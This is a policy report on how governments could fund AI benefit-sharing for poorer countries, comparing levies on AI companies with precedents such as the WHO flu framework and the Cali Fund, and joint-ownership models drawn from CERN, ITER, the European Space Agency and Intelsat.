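Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need fresh samples. Laboratories in more than 100 countries collect and share them through a network that the WHO coordinates. In 2007 Indonesia withheld its bird flu samples, because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that most Indonesians could not afford. WHO members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

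Under the framework, manufacturers that use the network make a yearly partnership contribution to the WHO. Together the contributions are meant to total $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run in 2010, and each company's share depends on its sales of flu products. The WHO spends most of the money on preparing countries for a flu pandemic and keeps some for responding to one. Companies have paid more than $200 million since 2012. Those that receive samples of potentially pandemic viruses also sign contracts with the WHO, in which vaccine makers typically promise it part of what they produce during a pandemic.

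No court can force a company to pay the partnership contribution, since the framework is not a treaty. But manufacturers need the network every year, and the bill is tiny compared with the several billion dollars they earn from flu vaccines.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend this exchange to other dangerous pathogens. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments, at least half as a donation. They would also make yearly payments. Countries cannot join the agreement until WHO members adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which is to contain the details.

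In May 2026 members gave the negotiators another year to finish the annex, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). One dispute is over whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, which the WHO would use to negotiate with each manufacturer. More than 80 countries, many of them African, have submitted draft contracts. The African and EU proposals both include binding contracts but differ on when a company's obligation to share benefits should begin. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that another round in September ended without consensus. Because the annex is unfinished, the scheme has collected nothing yet. The negotiators now aim to finish by May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026).

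Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that negotiators should rely less on controlling access to pathogens, because companies can often get samples or data elsewhere and it may be technically impractical to prove who used which sequence. He would instead enforce benefit sharing through governments' control over which products may be sold, which is much firmer. The same reasoning applies to AI. Kenya can tell whether a company sells a chatbot to Kenyans, even though nobody can work out how much a Kenyan newspaper archive added to the chatbot's profits.

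### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025, asks companies to pay for using genetic data from plants, animals and microbes. Scientists publish this data in free databases, and companies use it to develop medicines, cosmetics and seeds. The indicative rate is 1 per cent of a company's profit or 0.1 per cent of its revenue. Companies are expected to pay if they exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *2025 Annual Narrative Progress Report* (2026). Half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

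The fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion a year, but by the end of 2025 only one company had paid in, contributing $1,000. After $7 in interest and a $10 administration fee, the fund held $997, according to the office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By October 2026 three companies had paid in a total of $7,085 and two more had pledged $3,571, according to The Straits Times's *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

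Makowska (2026) used the accounts of 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries to estimate how much the fund could raise. Full participation would raise $3.6 billion a year, and the voluntary uptake she considered realistic would raise about $0.9 billion, which is about 127,000 times what the fund has collected so far. The fund could still reach that amount if governments create stronger incentives.

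The main weakness is that a company can use the data without paying. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told AFP that companies may well ask why they should contribute when their competitors do not (published in The Straits Times). A British government department invited AstraZeneca to be a "frontrunner" before the launch, but the company did not accept, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund for nature still empty as emails show industry hesitation*. GSK, Britain's other pharmaceutical giant, did not confirm its position. Each company could owe tens of millions of pounds a year under the guidelines.

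Companies also want every country to accept the fund's payment certificates, so that they do not pay twice for the same data. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation says that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use genetic data to find medicines. According to Sherrington and Healy's *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (2026), the federation also lobbied to weaken the fund's terms and called for a "radical rethink".

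At the UN biodiversity summit in Armenia in October 2026, the president's draft decision kept the same rates and supported issuing certificates on a trial basis. The draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would bar payouts before the next summit unless the fund reached $150 million. That summit will be in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

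### Seabed mining and oil spills

Under the UN's law of the sea treaty, minerals on the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction are the "common heritage of mankind". The International Seabed Authority issues mining contracts there and is supposed to share the proceeds, with particular attention to developing countries. One proposal is a royalty of 2 per cent of the metal's value in the early years and 6 per cent later.

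A company's contract would require these payments, but the authority has collected no royalties because commercial mining has not begun under its contracts. Companies may also be able to avoid the payments. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for seabed mining in international waters. The United States never joined the treaty, so a company with an American licence might pay the authority nothing.

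Levies for international purposes can work when national laws support them. Under a treaty on oil pollution, companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member country must contribute to the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds. Governments report who received the oil, and the funds bill those companies directly. A company cannot avoid the levy by moving its headquarters, because the bill depends on where the oil arrives.

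| Scheme | What it charges | Who collects | Is payment binding? | Who receives | Collected so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu framework | $28 million a year, divided by sales | WHO | No, but companies need the network | Countries preparing for a pandemic | Over $200 million |
| Pandemic annex | Yearly payments and a share of products | WHO | Yes, by contract, if members agree | Countries in need during a pandemic | Nothing |
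| Cali Fund | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | UN trust fund office | No | Developing countries; Indigenous peoples and local communities | $7,085 |
| Seabed royalties | Perhaps 2%, then 6%, of metal value | Seabed authority | Yes, by contract | All countries, especially developing ones | Nothing |
| Oil spill funds | An amount per tonne of oil received | The funds | Yes, by treaty and national law | Victims of spills | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

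An AI body would start in a weaker position than the WHO's flu network because frontier companies can train and sell models without the AI body's help. A voluntary levy on these companies would probably do about as badly as the Cali Fund, unless governments made payment a condition of selling AI in their countries.

### Promises to share future profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Companies would sign voluntarily but then be legally bound. In the paper's illustrative brackets, a company owes nothing on profit below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of the part above 10 per cent.

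Dennis and colleagues suggest that a trust, a global oversight body or organisations that specialise in cash transfers could distribute the money. The proposal relies on companies signing before they know whether they will owe anything. Signing at that stage costs them little and improves their reputation, which could make it compatible with their duty to shareholders. But if the windfall arrived, the payments could far outweigh that benefit, and shareholders might challenge them. No leading developer has adopted the clause.

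OpenAI once had an arrangement similar to the Windfall Clause. It capped investors' returns at a high level, and anything above the cap was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth around $130 billion. The non-profit now benefits even if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but it gave up most of the gains from extraordinary success, which is the case the Windfall Clause was designed for.

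The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. That is more than eight times the UN's target for its AI fund, but the foundation chooses what to support, and no country has a claim to any of the money. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, also to causes they choose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which may weigh the public interest against its shareholders' interests. Dennis and colleagues note that this status does not require it to distribute profits above any threshold.

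### Owning shares in AI companies

Under the AI Growth Bond that Dennis and colleagues describe, governments would own shares in companies across the AI supply chain instead of relying on company promises. The income would not be guaranteed, but a company that paid a dividend to other holders of the same class of shares would have to pay these governments too.

The shares would also act as a kind of insurance. If AI made its owners rich while destroying call-centre jobs in the Philippines, the shares would rise in value just as Filipinos needed help. They would be poor insurance against an AI crash, which could reduce the fund's income when governments were also short of money.

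Buying enough shares would be expensive. Technology companies tend to pay small dividends. At a yield of 0.5 per cent, the fund would need $200 billion of shares to receive $1 billion a year. If it also sold some shares and spent 3 per cent of its value annually, it would need about $33 billion, which is still 11 times the target for the UN's AI fund.

Alternatively, governments could require companies to issue new shares to the fund. A company worth $3 trillion could provide about $30 billion by issuing new shares equal to 1 per cent of its existing ones. Its other shareholders would bear the cost, as each would own slightly less of the company. But the company's home government would have to pass the law, and it might prefer to keep the shares for itself. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already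 promised, and any gains belong to the American government.

### Charges on compute, use and audits

A levy on compute would bring in money sooner than a claim on profits, because companies need chips long before they become profitable. If governments wanted to raise $1 billion a year from the 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity that researchers identified in 2024, the levy would be about $72 million per gigawatt. Building and equipping a gigawatt of capacity costs roughly $50 billion, or $10 billion a year if everything lasts five years, so the levy would add less than 1 per cent to the annual cost.

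Governments would have to collect the levy by law, and about $670 million would come from data centres in the United States. The US government already sees chips as a source of revenue for itself. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

A token tax charges for the use of AI systems. If governments taxed tokens where customers live, countries without data centres would get some revenue. Kenya, for example, could tax customers in Kenya even if the chips were in Texas. But a poor country would collect little because its people spend little on AI, so an international fund would still need rich countries to hand over some of what they collected.

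Curl suggests a more modest charge, in which an international body that enforced AI standards could audit the roughly 45 companies able to build their own foundation models, the large general models behind many AI products, and charge each about $200,000 a year. That comes to $9 million, which he rounds up to $10 million. He notes that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with a single law on financial reporting. Companies would have to pay the fees only if member states made audits compulsory.

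Audit fees would leave nothing to share with poorer countries. Each fee would pay for slightly less than a year's work by one mid-level UN officer in Geneva, but a serious examination of a frontier model would probably need several people and a lot of computing time. The body could charge the largest developers much more, but the money should still go towards better audits first.

### One company's bill

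Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of about $403 billion and a profit of about $132 billion in 2025. OpenAI had revenue of around $13 billion and lost money. The table applies three of the charges to both companies. It uses an assumed world output of $117 trillion, so the Windfall Clause would take effect at $117 billion of profit.

| Charge | Alphabet | OpenAI | Alphabet's payment as a share of $1 billion |
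|---|---|---|---|
| Cali rate on profit (1%) | $1.32 billion | Nothing | 132% |
| Cali rate on revenue (0.1%) | $403 million | $13 million | 40% |
| Windfall brackets | $150 million | Nothing | 15% |
| Audit fee | $200,000 | $200,000 | 0.02% |

The last column compares Alphabet's payment with the low end of Curl's estimate of $1–10 billion a year for a benefit-sharing body. Alphabet alone would cover the $1 billion minimum at the Cali rate on profit. But if companies could choose between the two Cali rates, any company whose profit exceeds 10 per cent of its revenue would pay less by choosing the revenue rate. Alphabet would save over $900 million this way, while OpenAI would choose the profit rate and pay nothing. An AI levy should therefore have a single rate or charge whichever amount is higher.

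Governments would also have to decide which revenue counts. The Cali Fund has the same problem. In its *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the COP17 Presidency asked ministers whether companies should pay on all their revenue or only on products that use genetic data. If Alphabet counted only Google Cloud, with revenue of roughly $59 billion, its bill would fall from $403 million to $59 million. But Google also uses AI in search and advertising, and nobody can say exactly how much of that income comes from AI. Charging total revenue is crude, but it gives companies less room to dispute what they owe.

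The Windfall Clause is a bad way to fund a permanent body, because a 12 per cent fall in Alphabet's profit would reduce its payment to zero. The clause could still raise large sums if one company came to dominate the economy. At the same level of world output, a company with $2 trillion of profit would owe about $177 billion a year, nearly 18 times the top of Curl's range.

The amount owed also depends on how many companies earn the profits. Ten companies with profits of $110 billion each would owe nothing, while one company that earned $1.1 trillion would owe almost $10 billion. To get a share of AI's gains however the market develops, governments would also need a levy on revenue or compute.

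### When a home government objects

A levy on profits gives companies a reason to report them where taxes are low. Many countries now apply a minimum tax of 15 per cent to large multinationals, which reduces the gain from doing so. But in January 2026 the governments behind the tax agreed to exempt US-based companies from much of it, so it would be hard to add an AI levy to the tax for the companies that matter most.

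The United States has also opposed other countries' charges. Canada cancelled its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That October, members of the International Maritime Organization postponed a decision on charging ships for their emissions after the United States threatened supporters of the charge with tariffs and visa restrictions. A coalition of small countries would be easier to intimidate than Canada.

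A levy on sales is probably the most practical option without American cooperation. About half of Alphabet's revenue comes from outside the United States, so a rate of 0.1 per cent on that half would raise around $200 million a year if every other country took part. Alphabet could not avoid the levy by moving its headquarters or data centres. A large market such as the EU could start alone, and companies would be unlikely to leave over so small a charge. However, American tariffs could cost the EU far more than the levy raised.

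Governments may also keep what they collect. Britain's digital services tax raises around £800 million a year, and the Treasury keeps it all. An agreement could encourage governments to collect an AI levy by letting each keep half of what it raises. Alphabet's $200 million would then provide only $100 million for the international fund, but the fund would receive nothing if governments didn't collect the levy.

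### Who ends up paying

Companies can pass some of the cost of a levy on to users. They are more likely to do so if the levy is charged on compute or tokens, and so rises with use, than if it is charged on profits. If users in the UN's 92 vulnerable countries accounted for 2 per cent of spending on AI, and companies passed on all of a $1 billion levy, those users would pay $20 million. Their countries would still be far better off if they received most of the proceeds.

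People who pay for AI but live in countries that receive nothing from the fund would lose out. A start-up in Brazil, for example, might pay higher prices and get no courses or computing time. Governments could exempt small customers, though large companies might then split their accounts to qualify. At rates as low as those in the Alphabet example, an exemption would probably cost more to run than it was worth.

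Collecting money from AI companies only once they are profitable would avoid raising prices for users now, but poorer countries might get nothing for years. Companies can postpone profits by spending all their revenue on data centres, and some may go bankrupt before they make a profit. A small charge on revenue or compute could pay for teachers and internet connections now, while a Windfall Clause would claim a share of any huge profits later. The fund should not borrow against that share or rely on it to promise permanent jobs.

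### A regulator that needs the industry to grow

Charging companies can also give a regulator a financial stake in their success. Suppose an inspectorate gets all of its $500 million budget from a levy of 0.1 per cent on industry revenue of $500 billion. If it orders a pause that reduces industry revenue by a fifth, it loses $100 million and may have to dismiss some of its inspectors. The seabed authority would face a similar conflict of interest, because it decides whether mining may go ahead and would collect royalties from it.

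Conditions attached to the money can matter too. The US Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half of its budget from industry fees. Since 1992 these have included fees from drug companies, and in return the agency has agreed to deadlines for faster reviews. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the agency disputed their analysis. The fees also pay for many more reviewers, so abolishing the fees without replacing the money would not necessarily make patients safer.

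Flat audit fees are safer than a percentage of revenue because an inspector does not lose income by delaying a model. They work best if the body sets them several years in advance and companies cannot choose a different auditor. If 45 companies paid equal amounts, losing one would reduce fee income by only about 2 per cent. But if three companies paid most of the fees, the body would depend on them nearly as much as it would on a large donor.

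Inspectors could avoid the problem if members' dues paid for their work and the levy went to a separate benefit-sharing fund. But the countries that received money from the fund would then have a financial reason to oppose limits on AI. If the levy raised $1 billion a year and a pause reduced it by 20 per cent, recipients would lose $200 million a year. A reserve of that size would cover the loss for one year, so governments would not have to vote against a pause to keep paying for clinics and teachers.

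## Joint ownership of an AI development project

Governments could build frontier AI together and own the results, instead of taxing the companies that build it. Each government's contribution would then be partly an investment. Depending on the rules, it could buy that government voting rights, contracts for its companies, access to the technology or a share of the profit.

The physics laboratory CERN, the ITER fusion reactor, the European Space Agency and the satellite organisation Intelsat are all joint projects, but their rules differ widely. In the example below, a poor member has 20 per cent of the votes under CERN's rules and 0.5 per cent under Intelsat's. But a country that pays nothing could do better under Intelsat's rules if the project keeps its technology secret.

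### CERN: equal votes and open results

CERN's 25 member states contribute in proportion to their national income, with each state's share capped at 25 per cent of the total. Germany pays the most, about a fifth, but has one vote in the governing council, like every other member.

CERN's convention bars military work and requires the organisation to make its results generally available, so a physicist in Bolivia can read them even though Bolivia pays nothing. The World Wide Web began at CERN in 1989 as a way to share data, and CERN later let everyone use it for free.

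Contracts usually go to the lowest adequate bidder. However, a company from a member whose companies have won too little business can win a supply contract by matching the lowest price, provided its own bid was no more than 20 per cent higher. Countries that cannot afford full membership can become associate members, as India, Pakistan and Brazil have. Associate members pay as little as a tenth of a full contribution, but have no vote and only limited access to contracts.

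### ITER: components in place of cash

China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The EU, as host, bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost, and the others bear about 9 per cent each. Members contribute mostly components rather than money. Each member can use all the knowledge the project generates, whatever its share of the cost.

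Members also wanted their companies to gain manufacturing experience, so they split even single components between them. European and South Korean companies, for example, make different sections of the same vacuum vessel. This spreads skills but makes it harder to fit the parts together, and repairs to faulty components have delayed the project. In 2006 the members expected construction to cost about €5 billion. The estimate has since more than quadrupled, and in 2024 ITER's managers postponed the start of research to 2034.

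ITER credits each component at a value fixed in advance, and the member that supplies it pays for any cost overrun. An AI project could use the same rule for donated computing time, though late delivery would do more damage because chips become obsolete faster than magnets.

### The European Space Agency: contributions that return as contracts

The European Space Agency has 23 members. All must fund its science programme and general budget in proportion to national income, but each chooses which other programmes to join. Each member has one vote, though only participants vote on an optional programme.

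Officials apply the agency's rule of geographical return by tracking a simple ratio for each member:

return coefficient = share of contracts ÷ share of contributions

If Portugal paid 2 per cent of the contributions and its companies won 1 per cent of the contracts, its coefficient would be 0.5, and the agency would try to direct more work to Portugal. The rule makes contributions much easier to defend in national parliaments. In November 2025 members pledged a record €22.1 billion for three years.

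Under the rule, the best company does not always get the work. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended phasing out the rule because it splits the space industry into too many small pieces. The rule also does little for a country with no companies able to do the work.

### Intelsat: shares, profits and an American majority

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide satellite network. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe its rules in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Members invested capital and paid for the satellite services they used. In return they received profits and free access to the project's inventions. Their companies also got contracts in proportion to each member's investment, but only if the companies were competitive on price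 and quality.

Votes depended on use of the network, which the founders first estimated from telephone traffic. The estimates included long domestic calls, such as those between California and Hawaii, which raised the American share to about 60 per cent. New members could together hold at most 17 per cent of the votes, and each founder's share shrank in proportion as they joined. Hadshar and MacAskill put the initial American share at 60.1 per cent and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5 per cent. A starting share of 61 per cent would fit that minimum better, since reducing 60.1 by 17 per cent gives 49.9.

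The United States could therefore block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, which required some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

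American control also declined. The founders had promised to renegotiate, and new agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent, no matter how much the United States used the network. Management passed from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself.

Poor countries benefited from Intelsat mainly as customers. Intelsat could not charge them more than it charged rich countries, so when competition forced prices down in the rich world, poor countries paid less too. Rich members gradually lost interest in this arrangement, especially after the Cold War, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

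### Five members and $10 billion

Suppose five members with a combined national income of $40 trillion spend $10 billion on a joint AI project. Under CERN's rules, or those for the space agency's compulsory programmes, they would pay in proportion to national income. Under Intelsat's rules, they would pay in proportion to their expected use of AI, which in this example is distributed more unequally among the members than income.

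| Member and national income | Pays by income | Votes under CERN or space agency rules | Pays by use | Votes under Intelsat rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superpower, $24 trillion | $6 billion | 20% | $6.5 billion | 65% |
| Large rich country, $8 trillion | $2 billion | 20% | $2 billion | 20% |
| Mid-sized rich country, $4.8 trillion | $1.2 billion | 20% | $1.1 billion | 11% |
| Large developing country, $2.8 trillion | $700 million | 20% | $350 million | 3.5% |
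| Poor country, $400 billion | $100 million | 20% | $50 million | 0.5% |

The table leaves out CERN's 25 per cent ceiling on any one member's share, which works for CERN's 25 members but would not work for the five here. It would cut the superpower's bill to $2.5 billion and more than triple the poor country's, to about $310 million.

If each member had one vote, the three smallest contributors could outvote the two that pay $8 billion of the $10 billion. Under Intelsat's rules, the superpower could decide ordinary matters alone. For important decisions, it would need the support of either the large rich country or both the mid-sized and developing countries. The poor country's 0.5 per cent share could never change a result, because no combination of the other members' votes would fall short of the required total by so little.

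Contracts follow a different pattern. In this example, the project spends $8 billion on outside companies. In open competition, the members' companies would win 75, 15, 8, 2 and 0 per cent of that spending, in the order of the table. For simplicity, the CERN column ignores the help for members that win too little. Companies from several members make equally good offers for $2 billion of the work, so under Intelsat's rules the project divides that part by investment.

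| Member | Contracts under CERN rules | Under space agency rules | Under Intelsat rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpower | $6 billion | $4.8 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Large rich country | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Mid-sized rich country | $640 million | $960 million | $700 million |
| Large developing country | $160 million | $560 million | $190 million |
| Poor country | Nothing | $80 million | $10 million |

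Geographical return moves $1.2 billion of work away from the superpower's companies. If their replacements charge 25 per cent more, the project gets $240 million less work for its money, a loss equal to 2.4 per cent of its budget. That may be a reasonable price for keeping five governments committed. But the poor country has to do $80 million of work in return for its $80 million contribution, and if its companies only pour concrete for the data centre, they will learn little about AI.

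Only Intelsat's rules give governments a profit. If the project earned $1 billion a year, the superpower would receive $650 million and the poor country $5 million. Both would earn 10 per cent on their investment, so the payments would not narrow the gap between them.

A sixth country that contributed nothing would have no vote and no share of the profit under any of the rules, and would win few if any contracts. The main benefit it could hope for is access.

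| | CERN rules | Space agency rules | Intelsat rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for members | Published results and use of the project's computers | Results of the programmes they join | Services at a standard price and free use of inventions |
| Access for the sixth country | Published results | Whatever the members release | Services at the same standard price |

If the project publishes its model, the sixth country can use it as freely as the poor member that paid $100 million, provided it has suitable computers. If the project keeps the model secret, the sixth country gets scientific papers at best under CERN's rules, but can buy the service under Intelsat's.

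### Proposals for AI

Many proposals use the name "CERN for AI", but some have little in common with CERN, which publishes its findings and has never had a monopoly on particle physics. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes bringing the training of frontier models into one facility and sharing the models under the supervision of an international monitoring agency. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* proposes merging frontier AI efforts into a single highly secure project.

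Other proposals follow CERN's model more closely. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for a single centre with CERN's independence and stable public funding. They argue that scattered investments in computing are no substitute. *CERN for AI*, by the European think tank CFG, concludes that no single European country can afford to compete in large general-purpose models.

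A later blueprint, CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, favours an EU joint undertaking, a legal form in which the EU, governments and often companies fund research together. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, gives larger contributors more votes on some decisions. If a CERN for AI adopted the same rules, larger contributors would have more control over those decisions than they do at CERN, where member states have equal votes.

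A research institute would need much less money than a frontier developer. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, Stanford University, 2022) proposes an institute that the United States and like-minded allies would fund and govern together. It would be smaller than CERN, whose particle collider cost about $4.75 billion. It would be at an American university, with the US National Science Foundation as its main sponsor. Allies would share the research, but the United States, as host, would probably gain most from the jobs and the researchers who stayed. One of the paper's stated aims is to reinforce American leadership.

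Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative that is aimed more directly at poorer countries. They suggest that it could buy access from frontier companies or pay them to adapt their systems, so members might own very little. It could negotiate lower prices and the deeper access to models that companies often refuse outsiders. It could also use AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, which would help countries that paid nothing. They also propose a separate AI Safety Project inspired by CERN and ITER, but it could have trouble getting access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

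*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, argues that mid-sized economies could also build competitive frontier models without the United States or China by pooling computers, data and staff, and by betting on promising methods that need less computing. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But some of them have already moved to American companies, and a new project would have to persuade them to leave.

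#### A draft treaty with an American majority

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines the opposite approach, a partnership of companies and allied governments under American leadership. MacAskill gives detailed rules for a similar project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

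The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares. Eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would hold 15 per cent between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent would be reserved for countries "in good standing", which mainly means they have stopped training their own frontier models. Members would need the project's permission for large training runs.

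Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition is important because companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. That is more than two-thirds, so only the other founders could block a major decision it supported.

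### What governments have committed

No group of governments has agreed to anything like MacAskill's treaty, but on 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a smaller project with the European Commission, the European Future AI Initiative. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office, describes a non-profit laboratory based on open science, with more than €1 billion to start. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes an earlier, similarly named plan by France, Germany and the Commission that was due to start in early 2026.

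Participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. At an assumed €2 an hour, this would be worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion over five years, so the in-kind contribution could be as valuable as the cash. That much computing power is enough for serious research, but the leading companies have clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips. The founders seem to recognise this, since they want the laboratory to look beyond large language models and pursue ideas too long-term for private investors.

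If the laboratory publishes its work, a university in Ghana could use the results for free, as it can use CERN's. The jobs and new companies would mostly be in Europe. AMD may also gain if researchers get used to its chips.

Other European plans involve more money but less joint ownership. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres) at a total cost of €30 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports only about €1 billion of firm commitments and notes that the chips would still be American. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) describes a plan by 19 EU countries to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI. According to *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (The Brussels Times, 2026), the Commission is also collecting gifts of models, computing time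 and training for European scientists from companies such as Nvidia and Google DeepMind.

### Costs beyond most countries' means

A joint project at the frontier could cost far more than the $10 billion in the example. MacAskill estimates that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the cost to the five imagined members would rise from 0.025 per cent of a year's national income to 2.5 per cent, which is more than many governments spend on defence.

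Higher project costs also make influence more expensive. In MacAskill's plan, only countries that provide more than 1 per cent of the investment get a seat on the board. A seat would require just over $100 million in a $10 billion project, but over $10 billion in a $1 trillion project, which would exclude most of the world.

A project can avoid this by choosing a cheaper goal, such as safety research or shared computers for universities. Members would give up the chance to control frontier AI, but most poor countries were unlikely to gain that control anyway.

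### Secrecy and open access

CERN can publish its results because a discovery about the Higgs boson does not help anyone carry out an attack. A frontier AI project would have to keep some models secret, at least until it had tested them, and its members might also want to protect commercial or military advantages. Intelsat had a milder version of this problem, because American arms-export rules made it difficult for the organisation to get technical information from military satellite programmes.

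CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests several levels of security, from open research to closely protected work. This seems sensible, but the most valuable work would probably also be the most secret. A country that relied on published results would get the safety papers and small models, while members used the best system to develop medicines and improve their industries.

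A right to buy services would protect outsiders better than a promise to publish. The project could sell monitored access to everyone at one price without releasing the weights. It would still have to decide which customers to refuse, and a clinic in Chad might not be able to afford the standard price. Reserving some computing time for poor countries would help with the price, but the project could still refuse customers for political reasons.

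### If the largest payer leaves

The United States left ITER in the late 1990s over its cost and rejoined in 2003. The agreement members signed in 2006 makes leaving harder. The host cannot withdraw, and the other members can leave only after ten years and must still pay their share of construction.

Without such a rule, the superpower's departure would leave the four smaller members in the example with its unpaid share. If it left under CERN's rules when every member had paid half its contribution, $5 billion of the work would remain to be paid for. The smaller members had expected to pay $2 billion of that, but would have to pay all $5 billion or abandon half-finished data centres.

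A superpower might be most tempted to leave a joint AI project once it had succeeded. If the data centres were on its territory, it could seize them and keep the technology for itself. MacAskill therefore proposes placing half of the computing capacity outside the United States and giving every founder's leadership a "kill switch" for the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock it.

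These measures might stop a sudden seizure but would be less effective against a gradual one, in which American companies working as contractors learned how to build the system and then built another. A rule like ITER's, which lets every member use the project's knowledge, would at least prevent a departing member from leaving the rest with nothing.

### Reserving shares for countries that cannot pay

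All four models exclude poor countries from ownership unless they contribute, which MacAskill tries to fix with his reserved 10 per cent. Half of it would be divided equally among countries in good standing, and the other half by population. If 150 countries with a combined 6 billion people qualified and the project distributed $1 billion of profit, Ethiopia, with 132 million people, would receive about $1.4 million, and Barbados about $336,000.

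At that level of profit, Ethiopia would get about a cent per person. If AGI earned $1 trillion a year, Ethiopia would get $1.4 billion, which could pay for many teachers and clinics. Like the Windfall Clause, the reserved shares are valuable mainly if AI becomes enormously profitable.

The shares also come with strict conditions. A country that trained a frontier model without permission would lose its payments and all AI-related trade. Members would decide who was in good standing, and the recipients would have little say. Under a fairer treaty, an independent panel would hear appeals, and a suspended country's payments would stay in a separate account until the panel had decided.

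### Is control the price of getting leading states to join?

MacAskill acknowledges that the small group of founders he proposes is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. He defends it because he doubts the United States would accept anything fairer, and because the realistic alternative may be a project it controls completely.

Intelsat's history supports him. The United States could have built a satellite network alone. COMSAT easily raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before other countries had signed anything. American negotiators kept the UN and developing countries out of the early talks, partly because they expected demands for one vote per country. With a smaller group and weighted votes, the negotiators reached an agreement in only two years.

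The five-member example supports the same conclusion. If the superpower rejected CERN's rules and stayed out, the poor country would have a quarter of the votes in a project with $4 billion. Under Intelsat's rules, it would have almost no influence over a project with $10 billion, but it could use what the project builds. A government that mainly wants better hospitals might reasonably prefer Intelsat's rules.

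However, other countries may have more bargaining power now than they had in 1964. Forethought's study of Intelsat points out that the United States led in satellites without much foreign technology, whereas its AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. European governments got better terms from Intelsat by negotiating as a group, and the countries in the chip supply chain could do the same. Poor countries would benefit only if that group negotiated for them as well.

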